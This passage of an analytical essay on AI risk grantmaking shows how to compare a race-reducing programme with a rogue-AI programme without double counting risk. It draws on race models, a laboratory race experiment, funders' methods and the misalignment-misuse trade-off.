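A wrong total matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on AI risk overall. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he considers, his model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. The mixed total of 19% is 46% higher than the correct 13%, so a government that set its budget in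 proportion to the total would overspend by 46%. Jones's answer also depends on how effective the spending is, which a total probability doesn't measure.

### The multiplier at which the order changes

A's narrow lead over B depends on the assumption that racing doubles the risk on each pathway. Suppose the analyst is confident of the pathway figures of 4%, 2%, 6% and 1%, which describe the world with racing, but unsure of the multiplier m. Racing then accounts for a share (m − 1)/m of the first three rows, which add up to 12%, and for all of the fourth. A removes a tenth of this:

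value of A = 0.1 × (12(m − 1)/m + 1) = 0.1 × (13 − 12/m)

B is worth 0.6 points whatever the multiplier m is, so A is better only if m exceeds 12/7, or about 1.7. If there were no race-only catastrophes, m would have to exceed 2.

| Multiplier | Value of A | Cut in the effect of racing that would match B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 1.7 | 0.60 | 10% |
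| 2 | 0.70 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 5.7% |

As the multiplier rises, the value of A approaches 1.3 points, the figure the double-counting analyst gave it. That figure would be correct only if every AI catastrophe required a race.

In the last column, a programme has to weaken racing by 8.6% to compete with B if the multiplier is 2, and by more than twice that if it is 1.2. If the multiplier is 5, the requirement falls only to 5.7%. This suggests that, above 2, the funder gains more from finding out how far a programme can weaken the race than from measuring the multiplier more precisely.

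### What race models say about the multiplier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how racing to build the first powerful AI affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

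A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own:

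1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore

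1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

Their formulas for all three states of knowledge give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

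The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more. Additional teams usually make it more dangerous, unless each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

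These probabilities cannot be used as estimates of the multiplier. At zero enmity, every team in the model chooses full safety, which eliminates the risk. All of the model's risk therefore comes from competition, so the multiplier has no finite value.

An analyst could add a risk that remains even at full safety. In the first row of the table, ignorant teams choose a safety level of one half. If 10% of AI projects would end in disaster even with full precautions, the race raises the risk to 55%, a multiplier of 5.5. If the remaining risk is 40%, the race raises it to 70%, a multiplier of 1.75. Both remaining risks are invented figures. A could thus rank well ahead of B or almost level with it, depending on how dangerous AI would be without the race.

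In a more recent model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that spreading the same resources over more companies shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of doom if one of them achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When there are enough companies, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

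Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer in this model, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below that size. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also examine policies including mergers, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer, and find that they improve welfare only in some environments. A funder therefore cannot assume that every measure aimed at the race has the same effect as programme A.

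### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as such models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half.

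Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

Players who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

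The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players in the 90% group were no more cautious than those in the 60% group, and players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and they contradict themselves about how it compares with the others. One chart's caption describes more unsafe play at the higher risk levels, but the discussion and the signs of the regression coefficients indicate less.

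The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. Players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it. In a more detailed analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for players who had just played safe themselves. But when the researchers let the overall level of unsafe play vary between pairs, the figure for these players dropped to about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

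The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe development in a round, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

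The experiment also does not measure a multiplier. Every player had a rival and a prize to win, so there was no group without competition to compare against. Unsafe development also earned players more in every round, which gave them a reason to choose it even if they had no interest in the race. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

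A version of the experiment in which some people played alone, for the same payments, would come closer to measuring how much competition multiplies risk. If people chose unsafe development in 30% of rounds when alone and in 60% against a rival, competition would double the risk of a setback under the experiment's rule. That multiplier would be for setbacks in a short game, and applying it to AI companies would require a further judgment about how cutting corners translates into catastrophes.

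Fernández Domingos and Han also built a theoretical model of their game, in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk is 10%, constant unsafe development does best. At 60%, the most successful strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. If companies respond similarly to losses they bear themselves, legal liability for accidents could reduce the AI race's multiplier without reducing the number of competitors. The participants' behaviour gives this only limited support, because they did not respond to the difference between 60% and 90%.

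### How funders choose grants

A funder can decide where to spend its next dollar by estimating how much that dollar would lower total risk, without adding up categories of risk such as racing and rogue AI. In the example, suppose the first million dollars spent on A prevents 0.7 points of risk and the second prevents 0.4, while the first million spent on B prevents 0.6 and the second prevents 0.5. A funder with three million dollars would then spend one million on A and two million on B.

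The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for humanity's long-term survival, uses a formal version of this method. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, each of its advisers specifies the value of giving each applicant more money, then adjusts the figures after discussion. The fund uses them to simulate different ways of dividing the money. The advisers assign values to organisations rather than to categories of catastrophe.

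Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also compares opportunities. The encyclopaedia article *Coefficient Giving* reports that the organisation chooses causes by their importance, how neglected they are and how much a funder could achieve, and that it tries to equalise the return on the last dollar across its programmes. If another dollar would do more good in one programme than another, it should move money there until the difference disappears.

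Open Philanthropy groups AI governance projects by kind of work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, a summary of its request for proposals, lists six kinds: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Open Philanthropy judges applicants on their theory of how the project would make a difference, their track record, their strategic judgment, and the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Its separate *Request for Proposals* for technical research divides the field by topic, such as adversarial machine learning and sophisticated misbehaviour in language models.

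A project against racing could fit several of the governance categories. Coefficient Giving lists companies' "if-then commitments" under company policy, and work towards an agreement between states would fall under international governance. None of these categories represents a share of the total risk, so overlap between them cannot lead to any catastrophe being counted twice.

The supply of good projects also affects where the money goes. If nobody applies to run programme A, ranking it above B doesn't change what gets funded. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to fund. Granted AI, a directory of grants, reproduces a notice that the governance request closed on January 25, 2026, and that the funder's staff would spend more time looking for gaps themselves.

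Double counting can still occur when assessing a single grant. A grantmaker might credit a proposed treaty with reducing the danger from racing and then add a second benefit for reducing the risk of rogue AI, which is how A was valued at 1.3 points. The same can happen when two teams each report the catastrophes their programmes would prevent. Grantmakers can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the pathways with and without the grant, then subtracting one total from the other.

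### Whether easing the race is worth the cost

Adding up a programme's effects on several pathways is not double counting, as long as each effect is counted once. This matters because some programmes reduce one risk and increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions lower the risk that a system turns against people but make the system easier for malicious people to control.

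If B relies on such a technique and raises the probability of misuse from 4% to 4.2%, B is worth 0.4 points instead of 0.6. A is then better as long as the multiplier exceeds about 1.3. An analyst who looked only at the rogue-AI row would miss the added misuse risk.

Reducing competition should not involve the same trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that race dynamics "increase the chances for all kinds of risks", and that measures to reduce them may be "uniform improvements", which lower the risk of an AI takeover or of catastrophic misuse without raising the other. The claim is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about incentives rather than measurements for each pathway. A is also not the only intervention that may have this advantage, since they mention independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers as other possible uniform improvements.

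They expect social measures to influence misuse more than a sudden takeover, because society could do little to stop a sufficiently powerful hostile system once someone had released it. Easing a race can help before the release by giving developers more time for testing. But if the extra time isn't enough to solve the technical problem, the multiplier for rogue AI could be lower than the one for misuse. In that case, an analyst who used the same multiplier for both would overestimate the value of A.

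A more practical objection is that funders may have little influence over a race. Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little to change how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, because that depends mostly on the technology. They see more opportunity in building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge or share their work. Competition between states may be even harder to influence. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI although both acknowledge that it could end in a global catastrophe.

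Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which quotes him, disputes the idea that each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If racing is not always the best response, a government may have reason to hold back when it expects its rival to do the same, and diplomacy could work by building that expectation.

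The ranking also depends on the chance of success. Suppose a campaign for a treaty costs as much as B, has a 5% chance of success, and would halve the effect of racing if it succeeded. With a multiplier of 2, success would lower the total risk by 3.5 points, so the campaign would lower it by 0.175 points in expectation, less than a third of B's 0.6. The campaign would match B if its chance of success were about 17%. Someone who double-counted its benefits would value success at 6.5 points and choose the campaign over B at any chance above about 9%.
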